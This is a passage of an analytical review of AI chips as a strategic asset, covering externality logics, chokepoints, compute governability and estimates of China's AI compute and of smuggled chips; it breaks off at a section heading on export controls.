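Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call the cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics. They argue that computer chips in general have shown all three. For AI chips specifically, the three logics differ considerably in strength.

**Cumulative logic.** Some industries have such high barriers to entry that whoever leads tends to stay ahead. Ding and Dafoe's main example is aircraft engines, where China's manufacturers still lagged behind the top producers despite government support. AI chips fit this logic well. Hwang put the cost of one advanced fab at up to $20 billion, and ASML's EUV machines took decades to develop. A private company that tried to catch up would bear the whole cost, while much of the benefit of a domestic producer would go to the country. This is a reason for governments to subsidize the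 industry, especially in countries that are behind.

**Infrastructure logic.** Some technologies benefit a whole economy or military, and no single buyer has a reason to pay for the full benefit. Railways benefited American industry in this way. Radar could have benefited the whole German military, but the navy, which began work on it in the early 1930s, shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off.

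AI chips can also be useful in almost any industry, but the externality is less obvious. American technology companies spend so heavily on data centres that it is hard to argue the United States as a whole invests too little in AI chips, although universities and small companies may have too few. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite a study which found that chip companies capture most of the gains from their research. The benefits also cross borders easily, because a company in Brazil can rent chips in Virginia.

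**Dependency logic** applies where supply is concentrated, substitutes are scarce and someone could cut the supply off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British naval blockade then stopped the shipments to Germany. The externality arises because each company that buys from the best or cheapest supplier ignores the harm a cut-off would do to the country.

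This is the strongest of the three for AI chips, and it applies to both China and the United States. A Chinese developer that buys from Nvidia makes China more dependent on the United States, and an American cloud company that orders chips made by TSMC makes the United States more dependent on Taiwan.

The logics can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster, longer-range ships against reliance on distant suppliers, since Britain had plenty of coal but imported its oil. Ding and Dafoe see a similar conflict in export controls on chipmaking equipment. American companies had about half of the world market, which let Washington put pressure on China. But every sale they lost because of the controls could go to a European or Japanese competitor and weaken the American lead that made the pressure possible.

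### Whether dependency gets too much attention

Ding and Dafoe argue that the dependency logic has drawn "a disproportionate share of the attention" in discussions of AI, partly, they suggest, because research on economic statecraft concentrates on trade and financial sanctions. In their view the infrastructure logic matters most, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Such technologies have typically taken decades and many further inventions to spread. A country could therefore secure all the chips it wants and still fall behind because its companies and armed forces are slow to use them.

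They wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and their timescale of decades may prove too long. Their complaint is also about AI as a whole, but for chips alone, the emphasis on dependency seems justified, given TSMC's dominance. The complaint is more convincing as a warning to researchers who measure a country's strength in AI by its access to chips.

A related mistake is to treat a whole industry as strategic when only parts of it are. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries. Japan dominated only certain types, such as grinders for ceramics, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that could have made America less dependent on Japan. Export controls on "chips" could go wrong in the same way if officials did not distinguish products with few suppliers from those with many.

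### Weaponized interdependence

Ding and Dafoe explain why a government should worry about a supplier, but say less about how a government comes to control a supplier that its rivals need. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) addresses this question. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

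The theory begins with companies that have no political aims. Banks, for instance, want to use the messaging system that other banks already use, and manufacturers want the supplier with the most experience. Over time, most connections run through a few hubs, which are hard to replace because many users would have to leave at once. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

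Besides authority over the hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between banks, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies had the legal means to obtain information from SWIFT and to cut countries off from it. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies, and US intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from them. But the US government had no comparable institution for making those companies exclude other countries.

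AI chips give the United States a powerful chokepoint because the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue export controls and the foreign direct product rule extends them to TSMC's factories. But ASML and the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory answer to other governments, and Farrell and Newman expect governments to need each other's cooperation when control is divided this way.

The panopticon effect is much weaker for chips than for SWIFT. A bank uses SWIFT for every message, whereas a chip's maker receives no information from the chip about who owns it after it leaves the factory. This helps explain why estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China vary so widely. Cloud services are an exception, because providers deal with their customers continuously and can see how much compute they use.

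Farrell and Newman also expect chokepoints to lose power as states use them. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips and whether it needed its own factories. They think American allies could do more damage to US power than China or Russia, because allies control important hubs or could build credible alternatives.

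The theory of weaponized interdependence quickly became popular, and Farrell and Newman later warned in a chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, that people were using the term for all kinds of economic pressure. "Chokepoint" is also used too broadly. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan 2026), a report on a talk by Chris Miller of Tufts University, applies it to supply-chain weaknesses that hold back AI. But a shortage of packaging capacity, for example, can hold back AI without giving any government power over another.

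Officials had debated these forms of coercion, but the same chapter suggests that scholars took them up only "fitfully" partly because existing theories had no obvious place for them. Research on sanctions dealt with access to a country's domestic market, and many political economists thought of global networks as a source of efficiency.

### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues approached compute from another direction. They wanted to know how governments could regulate AI, and they compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, and with the finished model, on the four properties that they say make it governable:

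| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the researchers give reasons for them. Large clusters are detectable because of the electricity they use. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A satellite can photograph such a building, but the photograph can't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model or running a company's email.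 A determined government could also build underground.

People can be excluded from using computing power partly because two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. Any number of people can use the same algorithm at once, which makes access to it harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

The four properties matter for competition between states as well as for regulation, but they do not help every government equally. A government can inspect data centres on its own territory far more easily than a rival's, and it can exclude a foreign buyer only if it has authority over the supplier. The concentration of the supply chain is a weakness for most countries.

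### Testing the oil comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, another physical input that governments have learned to control. They point out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and that once a developer publishes a trained model, others can use it without the compute needed to train it. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, think oil is a better analogy than nuclear technology. Campanella and Haigh (2025) likewise predict that chips and the data they support "will be the oil of the future".

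There are good reasons to compare computing power to oil. Russell and McGravey point out that both involve dominant private companies, competition between states and vulnerable supply chains. Ding and Dafoe call oil the prototypical strategic asset because all three of their logics for what makes an asset strategic apply strongly to it. But the comparison is less reliable for predicting what happens in an embargo.

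An oil embargo can do serious damage quickly because oil is used up when burned, and countries burn so much that they find it hard to store enough. Chips keep working after the supplier stops selling, so a country that loses access keeps its existing data centres but can't buy the next generation of chips. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the GPU performance a dollar can buy doubles every two to two and a half years, so after five years the same money buys four to almost six times as much. Stockpiled chips therefore fall far behind what a rival can buy, whereas stored oil keeps its energy. These estimates describe the performance of new chips, not the resale price of old ones, which could stay high if new chips were scarce.

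A chip embargo therefore works slowly. Suppose a country holds 10% of the world's compute when the embargo begins, all its chips keep working, and the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the year to November 2026. The country's share would fall to 3.8% after one year and 1.5% after two. These figures don't measure the harm to its AI industry, because a smaller share does not necessarily mean worse models.

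Unlike an oil field, a chip industry can also be built, and an embargo gives a country a reason to try. Germany's experience with nitrates is a closer precedent than most of the history of oil. German industry learned to make synthetic nitrogen, and according to Ding and Dafoe, the country might have lost the First World War much earlier without it. A domestic substitute for the best AI chips would take far longer to develop, given the cumulative advantages of TSMC and ASML.

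The oil comparison can also draw attention to the wrong part of the supply chain. Russell and McGravey recommend international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips. Raw materials matter, but factories and machines are the tightest chokepoints in making AI chips. Oil has many sellers, and Farrell and Newman cite it as a market with no single point of control. In this respect, a chip embargo should be easier to enforce than an oil embargo because there are fewer companies to persuade.

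Developers can use chips located almost anywhere through a cloud service, whereas oil has to be shipped to its user. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips. Renting weakens controls on chip shipments, but it gives the provider more power than a chip seller has, because the provider can end the service at once. Rented compute resembles oil more closely than purchased chips do, since the customer needs a continuous supply and has nothing left when it stops.

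### Research questions the theorists posed

These works left a number of questions for others. Some have received attention since, at least in part:

- Hwang asked how far the United States could deny China advanced computing power, and how far China could make or acquire its own. Epoch AI now estimates the compute in each country, though with wide margins of error.
- Sastry and colleagues asked which controls would push activity into less regulated countries or encourage a supply chain without American technology. Economists have begun to study what export controls do to innovation at Chinese companies.
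- They also asked how other countries would respond to competition between great powers, and whether those countries would have to choose a side. Woodward and Rogoyski's work on the US order against Anthropic's models bears on this.
- Another of their questions was whether a state could prove how much compute it has, and what it uses it for, without revealing secrets. They suggested pilot studies, like the 1988 experiment that showed seismographs could detect nuclear tests. Engineers are working on the technical side.
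- They expected better algorithms and hardware to bring any given AI capability within reach of more people over time, so that controls would decide when others obtain it and not whether they do. They asked what governments should do with the time they gain, which seems to remain largely open.
- Ding and Dafoe asked whether "strategic" should describe a single invention, a technique or a whole industry. There seems to be no agreed answer.
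- They also proposed a fourth logic, the "poisoned chalice", for cases where a supplier could tamper with a component before delivery. A buyer of foreign AI chips may need to worry about this as well as about losing supply.

### How dependence becomes leverage

None of these theories provides a way to measure how much political influence a state gains from another state's dependence. Even dependence can be hard to measure. When the clothing company Avtex announced in 1988 that it would close, the US military discovered that Avtex was its only source of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that year that neither the Defense Department nor industry could measure how far American weapons relied on foreign suppliers.

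Market share is the usual substitute for a proper measure, but it can be misleading. In 1941 Japan relied on the United States for 80% of its oil, and the American embargo had devastating effects on its armed forces. But Japan went to war with the United States within months rather than give in.

A simple bargaining model shows what market share leaves out. Leaving aside pride and the fear of further demands, a government has reason to yield to a threat when

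p × L > K

where p is the probability that the other state will really cut off supply, L is the loss this would cause after the target has found what substitutes it can, and K is the cost of doing what the other state wants. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $100 billion and the concession would cost it $70 billion. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real, its expected loss is $50 billion and it should refuse. At 80%, the expected loss is $80 billion and it should yield. The supplier's market share is the same in both cases.

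All three quantities are hard to estimate for AI chips. China's loss depends on how long the cut-off lasts and how good Huawei's chips become during it. The probability that Washington carries out a cut-off depends on how much revenue it is willing to let Nvidia lose. What Beijing would give up by yielding depends on the demand, and it might consider a concession on Taiwan worse than any possible loss of chips. If Washington wants only to slow China's military, and not to win a concession, the size of the loss matters more than whether Beijing would yield.

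A dispute in 2025 shows why this gap matters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on chip sales to China by arguing that the United States is better off if China depends on American designs, as Phenomenal World (2025) reports. Security experts and former officials called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military lead in AI. Both positions are consistent with the theory. A chokepoint works only while the target relies on it, which favours selling, but the chips also strengthen the buyer. To judge between the two positions, researchers would need to know how much faster Chinese companies switch to domestic chips when they can't buy Nvidia's, and what Beijing would concede to regain access.

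## How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%. They differ partly because Chinese companies can own chips at home or rent them abroad, and few published figures count both. The estimates also refer to different dates in a fast-growing industry, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

### Why the published shares differ

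| China's share | What the figure measures | Date | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Computing power of chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, Chinese chips other than Huawei's |
| About 10% | Computing power of chips that ended up in China | 2022 to 2026 | Compute rented abroad, undeclared imports |
| About 11% | Electrical power that Chinese-owned chips draw | End of 2025 or later | Same as for the 5% figure |
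| About 15% | Computing power of known AI supercomputers in China | March 2025 | Most of the world's AI supercomputers |

The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates how many chips each designer has sold and divides them among the buyers. The estimates for the largest American buyers are partly guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them, then checks the result against their capital spending.

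By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google owned roughly 25%. If a Chinese company rents chips from a cloud provider, Epoch AI counts them as the provider's. Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer in the data. Other Chinese designers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 200,000 Nvidia H100s, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, so including them would add about one percentage point to the Chinese share.

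The customs-based 10% figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts computing power located in China rather than computing power owned by Chinese companies. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. If Chinese companies legally own 5% of a world total of about 20 million H100e, they have about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to just over 8%, and including chips from smaller Chinese designers would raise it to about 9%. Some smuggled chips may appear in the customs data, because Chinese customs records include server imports that the exporting country did not record.

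Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same ownership data as the 5% figure but measures computing power in gigawatts. This raises China's share to 11.5%, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing. The two figures together imply that Chinese-owned chips draw about 2.3 times as much power per H100e as the world average. Gigawatts are a sensible unit for planning an electricity grid, which is one reason Europe 2031 uses them, but they overstate the computing power of countries with inefficient chips.

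Counting chips without adjusting for their speed has a similar effect. The market research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026 and reach about 13% of the global market.

The 15% figure is the oldest. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, attributes it to Epoch AI and gives the American share as about 70%. The underlying survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. The researchers believed the split between countries was broadly representative, but companies and countries differ in how much they disclose, so the survey could have overstated or understated China's share. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters through July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data included only verified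 systems.

Even if the 15% figure was right in March 2025, it could have been wrong a year later. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country that started with 15% of that total and doubled its own computing capacity in a year would end up with about 9%.

### ChinaTalk's two estimates

ChinaTalk tried to estimate all the compute that China can use, including chips it rents abroad. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply from four sources:

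| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million H100e. Without the rented chips, it is about 1.8 million, or 9%.

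The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies whose accounts provide good evidence of sales to China. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which amount to only about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. H100e therefore understates what China gained from these purchases, which is a bigger problem than any error in the number of chips sold.

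Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Zakaria took sales figures from company reports and other estimates, but used rated speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice.

The rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria estimated ranges for known projects and multiplied the result to allow for projects nobody has found. The known projects include a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. He asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that if providers track this figure, they do not publish it or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government. A more recent estimate is close to Zakaria's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*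 (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Chinese government figures provide a partial check. According to Tao, figures released at a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI compute at 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop here is a billion billion 16-bit operations per second, and an H100 performs about 990 trillion, so this equals roughly 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a later official speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But that would mean the official total doubled in six months, and the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. Without knowing which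 machines officials included, it is hard to tell how well the official figure supports Zakaria's estimate.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need. He arrived at 2.8 million without seeing Zakaria's result, which he reports as about 2.7 million.

Corvino first estimated that inference, which means running finished models for users, keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy at all times. Companies that build AI models into their own software account for about 50,000 of these. Recommendation systems on apps such as Douyin account for another 30,000, and a mixed category that includes surveillance and military uses accounts for 45,000. The about 300 million people who ask a chatbot only a few short questions a day together need the equivalent of just 1,000 H100s.

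Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night. Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time, so having 237,000 in use on average requires about 431,000 in total. For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and increased this by half, because he suspects that Chinese companies understate their use. Adding other developers and other kinds of model gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips work for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, this requires about 128,000 dedicated H100e.

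The inference and training chips add up to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino multiplied this by five, to about 2.8 million, because he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, while the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between jobs. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. He took this range from conversations and common estimates, and he acknowledges that the result is extremely sensitive to the percentage assumed.

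Corvino also appears to correct for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are unused for much of the year, yet he divides all of it by 20%. If 20% is the share of chips at work at a given moment, he should have divided only the number of working chips by it, which would be 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. That would give about 1.4 million H100e, half his figure.

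The two ChinaTalk estimates support each other less than their nearly identical totals suggest. Corvino describes his result as China's stock of chips, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Together, the estimates still indicate that China can probably use a few million H100e, rather than a few hundred thousand or tens of millions.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

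Satellite images let researchers study individual sites without relying entirely on sales figures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. The buildings in one of the three zones looked nearly identical to the others but had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling, enough for computers that draw 286 megawatts.

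To find out which buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. Three of the four showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's directory entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the power capacity of those three at 170 megawatts and their cost at $6.4 billion. It projects that the fourth will open in December 2026.

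To estimate which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them and that each building contains the models available at the time. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

According to the study, the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, or roughly 1.1 million H100e. That is about equal to the combined computing power of all the chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

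Estimating a national total from Horinger is harder. China would need more than 20 such sites to house the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria estimated inside the country. Many chips may sit in smaller data centres that are difficult to recognise from above, or Zakaria's total may be too high, and the Horinger study can't show which. It is also only a limited check on Huawei's sales, because Cottier and Bye used estimates of those sales to work out which chips the buildings contain.

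### The evidence on smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It covers chips physically moved into China in violation of US export controls through the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI used two types of evidence. The first consists of indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this:

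- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did.
- **Megaspeed:** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only some 86,000 at its sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. These chips are missing from an inventory, which does not show that they went to China.

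Researchers who count only chips named in documents find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found records of Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, since its purchase records cover only about six months and many documents do not name the chips.

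Epoch AI's second type of evidence comes from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Journalists counted sellers and asked some of them how much they sold. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. The *Financial Times* later reported sales of more than $1 billion between April and July 2025, while the United States blocked exports of the H20.

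Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so both types of evidence should give about the same total. But they are not fully independent, because the *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products, and some of the chips it described may also be in the indictment.

### How Epoch AI turned the evidence into an estimate

For the alleged cases, the basic calculation is:

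smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators detect

For the market evidence, it is:

smuggled compute = number of sellers × chips per seller × H100e per chip ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Epoch AI gave each a range of plausible values. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

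Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers handled smuggled chips in 2024, a range it took from an earlier CNAS estimate. It widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. A seller could handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more while the H20 ban was in force. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers.

The detection rate matters most for the alleged cases. Epoch AI assumes, as its central estimate, that investigators and journalists have found 25% of smuggling. The main text gives a range of 10–80%, while a footnote gives 10–60%. Epoch AI drew partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That expectation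 is reasonable, but no one has measured the rate for chips.

The estimate based on alleged cases had a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate based on market evidence had a median of about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving the alleged cases more weight, and got a combined median of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

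The combined median is closer to the market figure even though the alleged cases carried more weight. Both sets of results include a few very large totals, and averaging spreads their influence over more of the combined results, which raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, but some of the apparent gain in precision may be misleading if both methods have the same errors.

### Why a simple division gives a different answer

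Dividing the 282,000 alleged H100e by the 25% detection rate gives about 1.1 million, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 from the alleged cases. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI discounting the allegations before dividing.

A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments were diverted to China, with a midpoint of about 106,000 H100e. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, and if it ends at the full 111,000, the midpoint is about 55,000. The other ten cases add about 30,000, bringing the total to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumed that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Dividing this by 25% gives about 610,000.

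The remaining gap comes from the simulation. When several uncertain inputs have lopsided ranges, the median of the simulated results generally differs from a figure calculated using only the inputs' medians. The final figure of 660,000 differs from both because it includes the market evidence.

In the same reconstruction, the 153,000 H100e in known cases imply a total of about 190,000 if the detection rate is 80%, and about 1.5 million if it is 10%. These totals are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the alleged cases, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for nearly all of the interval's width.

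### What share of China's compute was smuggled

To turn the estimate into a share of the chips in China, one has to add the chips that China bought legally or made itself:

smuggled share = smuggled compute ÷ (smuggled compute + legal and domestic compute)

Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as a quarter of China's legal and domestic compute, which implies about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 brings the total to 1.86 million, of which the 660,000 is about 35%. The share is 19% at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end. With Zakaria's larger figure of 1.36 million for legal and domestic compute, the shares are about 33% for the median, 18% for the low end and 54% for the high end.

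Smuggling could therefore have supplied from under a fifth to more than half of the AI compute in China. At the high end, most of that compute would have arrived despite the export controls. At the low end, if China would otherwise have bought freely, the controls would have kept out far more compute than they let through.

The effect on the balance with the United States is much smaller. Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's compute by the median estimate and about 8% at the high end. Even the high estimate would raise China's share by ownership from 5% to only about 13%.

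### How other smuggling estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS had estimated smuggling in 2024, and Zakaria extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compared the three estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
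| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers moved better chips. For 2024, it assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwell chips such as the B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The estimates overlap, but they support each other less than three independent studies would, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market largely as CNAS had. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro accusations became public.

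The more recent *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This probably adds no new evidence, since it is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips and may be the same estimate. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 is in H100e rather than number of chips.

### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records

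Trade statistics can point to undeclared trade even when investigators catch no one. The exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so a large difference between their records may mean that some trade was undeclared.

China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Juniewicz considers this discrepancy consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, September 2026).

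At the prices Epoch AI used for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and at those prices it would buy 90,000 to 120,000. Both amounts would be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but they can't be added to it because some of these servers may already be among the alleged cases.

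Two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, if a server made in Malaysia travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. A server's value also depends on the chips inside, and customs categories don't always separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia has been building data centres, so the increase alone is weak evidence of smuggling. Comparing the equipment that entered the country with what its data centres installed would be much more informative.

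### Data that would narrow the range

The most valuable missing figure is how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria's low and high estimates for it differ by 1.2 million H100e, which is more than his central estimate for the chips Chinese companies have made. If cloud providers reported totals by the country of the customer's parent company, a government could publish a national figure without naming anyone. However, providers may not always know who ultimately controls a customer. The November 2026 licensing rule for remote access could produce some of this information if BIS releases totals from the applications.

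To estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China, researchers most need to measure what share of them is detected. Suppose they obtained the serial numbers of a representative sample of smuggled chips in China and could trace 40% of them to known cases. If the known cases involved 200,000 chips, the estimate would be 200,000 ÷ 0.4, or 500,000 chips. Nvidia or the server makers would have to help match the serial numbers, and a representative sample would be hard to get because sellers have strong reasons to avoid attention. Chip location checks could eventually provide similar data for newer models.

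The two largest alleged cases are also worth studying more closely. A trial of the Supermicro employees could establish how many servers reached China, and a full inventory could show whether Megaspeed's missing chips exist elsewhere. The two cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e, and the simulation multiplies any error in their counts by roughly four.

Data on Chinese-made chips may be the easiest to improve. Several Chinese chip designers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses could reveal how many chips they have shipped. Independent tests of Huawei's chips would show how much of their rated speed customers can use. Even a small survey of Chinese data centres would help with estimates like Corvino's if it recorded what fraction of their chips were installed and working.

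## Whether export controls slow or speed Chinese innovation

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the compute available to China. US export controls may have lowered that share by denying Chinese factories the best chipmaking machines, or raised it by leaving Chinese buyers without foreign alternatives. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in 2024 that the controls were working and that Chinese technology was years behind. But René Haas, who runs the British chip designer Arm, warned in 2025 that the controls force "other ecosystems to grow up".

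Economists have tried to measure the effect, but their results conflict. In a 2025 survey of research, Mohr and Trebesch called the effects of export controls on the targeted countries severely understudied. In the Clark Center's *Chip War* poll of US economists, with responses weighted by confidence, 57% were uncertain whether the chip controls would do much to preserve American dominance over ten years, and 63% agreed that the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry.

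### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

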